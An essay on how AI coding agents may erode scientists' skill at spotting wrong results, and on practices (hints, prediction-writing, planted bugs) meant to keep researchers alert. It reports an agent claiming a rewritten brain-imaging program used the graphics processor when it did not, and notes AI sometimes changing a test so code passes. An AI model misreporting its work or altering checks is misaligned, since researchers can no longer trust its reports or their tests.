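Ben Dichter, who runs a neuroscience software company, writes in The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists 'vibe code'?* that he has seen brilliant researchers spend months learning to program analyses that an agent could now produce in hours. They could use that time to run more experiments, and would then encounter more wrong results. In the earlier example, bugs caused two large gains in every 100 experiments. A researcher who runs 100 experiments and recognizes 80% of these gains as false learns to distrust a result 1.6 times on average. A researcher who runs 500 would see ten false gains, and would need to recognize only 16% of them to learn that lesson as often.

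If an AI agent produces five times as many results in a day, the researcher has a fifth of the time to examine each one. The researcher also learns nothing from a bug that the agent finds and fixes before reporting a score.

Researchers may become suspicious of whatever the AI produces after an experience like the one Poldrack describes in The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rewrite a brain imaging program so that it would run faster on his Mac's graphics processor. He soon had a working program, and Claude said it used the graphics processor. Quick tests showed that it didn't, and that it was much slower than the original. Hours of debugging revealed that the algorithm could not run on that processor.

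Poldrack had been telling researchers since 2016 to assume their code contained errors, so he was already skeptical before the AI made its mistake. The symptom, a slow program, was also disappointing. Such lessons will become rarer as agents improve. If an agent gets 95% of requests right, as in BOBA-BENCH, someone who checks 20 pieces of its work will find one mistake on average, and may conclude that the other 19 checks were a waste of time.

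Researchers can also suspect the AI's work when the flaw is in their own request. If a researcher asks an agent to predict high blood pressure from every column except the diagnosis, the agent follows the request by including the drug column. Checking whether it did what was asked won't catch the problem, which is that a patient's drugs can reveal the diagnosis.

Judging a result is a different skill from fixing code. Seeing the problem with the drug column takes some knowledge of medicine, not programming, and anyone can run a label-shuffle test, even if they have never fixed a crash. I think this is the strongest of the three replies, but it doesn't cover everything.

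The tie rule in the gzip study was a few lines of code, and people found it by reading the code. For this reason, Dichter considers the ability to read and criticize code essential. Poldrack writes that we don't yet know whether people can become good at reviewing code without first learning to write it.

### Practices meant to keep researchers alert

The practice with the best evidence is to have the AI give hints instead of answers, as in the trial with high school students, but that evidence is limited to school mathematics. Leaving people to think for themselves can also go too far. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which those who got only prompts to reflect on their work were much less likely to revise it than those who were told what to change.

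Some AI products now have learning modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and a similar setting in Claude Code, that explain more and do less of the work for the user. Shen and Tamkin mention these modes but did not test them. The Next Web remarks that Anthropic sells the assistant it is warning about, so the trial could be unusually candid or the start of a sales pitch for such modes.

In the trials, asking for explanations and reviewing each changed file correlated with better understanding, but participants chose whether to do these things, so the evidence is only suggestive.

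Other proposals rest on experience. Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, offer the best-known set, and Poldrack, one of the authors, summarizes it in his essay under four themes:

- Researchers need to know their subject and closely examine any code that produces a scientific result.
- They should describe the problem clearly before the AI starts, and give it the information it needs and little else.
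- They should write tests first and then the code. AI can help with the tests, but it sometimes writes inadequate ones or changes a test so that the code passes.
- They remain responsible for the code, and "AI wrote it" is no excuse for a wrong result.

The essay includes no test of whether people who follow these rules make fewer errors or stay more suspicious. *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs*, published in The Transmitter, also includes no such test of the principles that one group of neuroscientists agreed on. Under these principles, researchers should know how they could prove an AI's output wrong, and should check it with scripts instead of asking the model to check itself. The second principle is at least consistent with the models' poor code reviews in BOBA-BENCH.

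According to The Next Web, medical researchers have proposed that trainees first become competent without AI, then learn how far to trust it, and only then use it under supervision. The proposal relies on learning theory and on trials like Shen and Tamkin's, because there is no direct evidence from medical training yet.

Barnes recommends breaking code on purpose, for example by changing a "<" to a ">", and then seeing whether the tests fail. This is useful when one agent has written both the code and its tests. It checks only the tests, but a supervisor could also use planted bugs to train researchers, by hiding a leak in a copy of a student's project and asking the student whether the score is believable. Ferman and Finamor set a similar trap but did not measure whether people were more careful the next time.

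The easiest practice is to write down a prediction before the agent starts, much as Karpathy advises stating a hypothesis before each experiment. The researcher in the flower experiment might write that the new classifier should score between 90% and 97%, and that a higher score, such as 100%, calls for a label-shuffle test, however welcome it is. This works no matter who wrote the code, and it gives researchers regular feedback on their own judgment, which they no longer get from debugging. It would not catch a leak that raises the score from 92% to 96%, because 96% is a result the researcher both predicted and hoped for.
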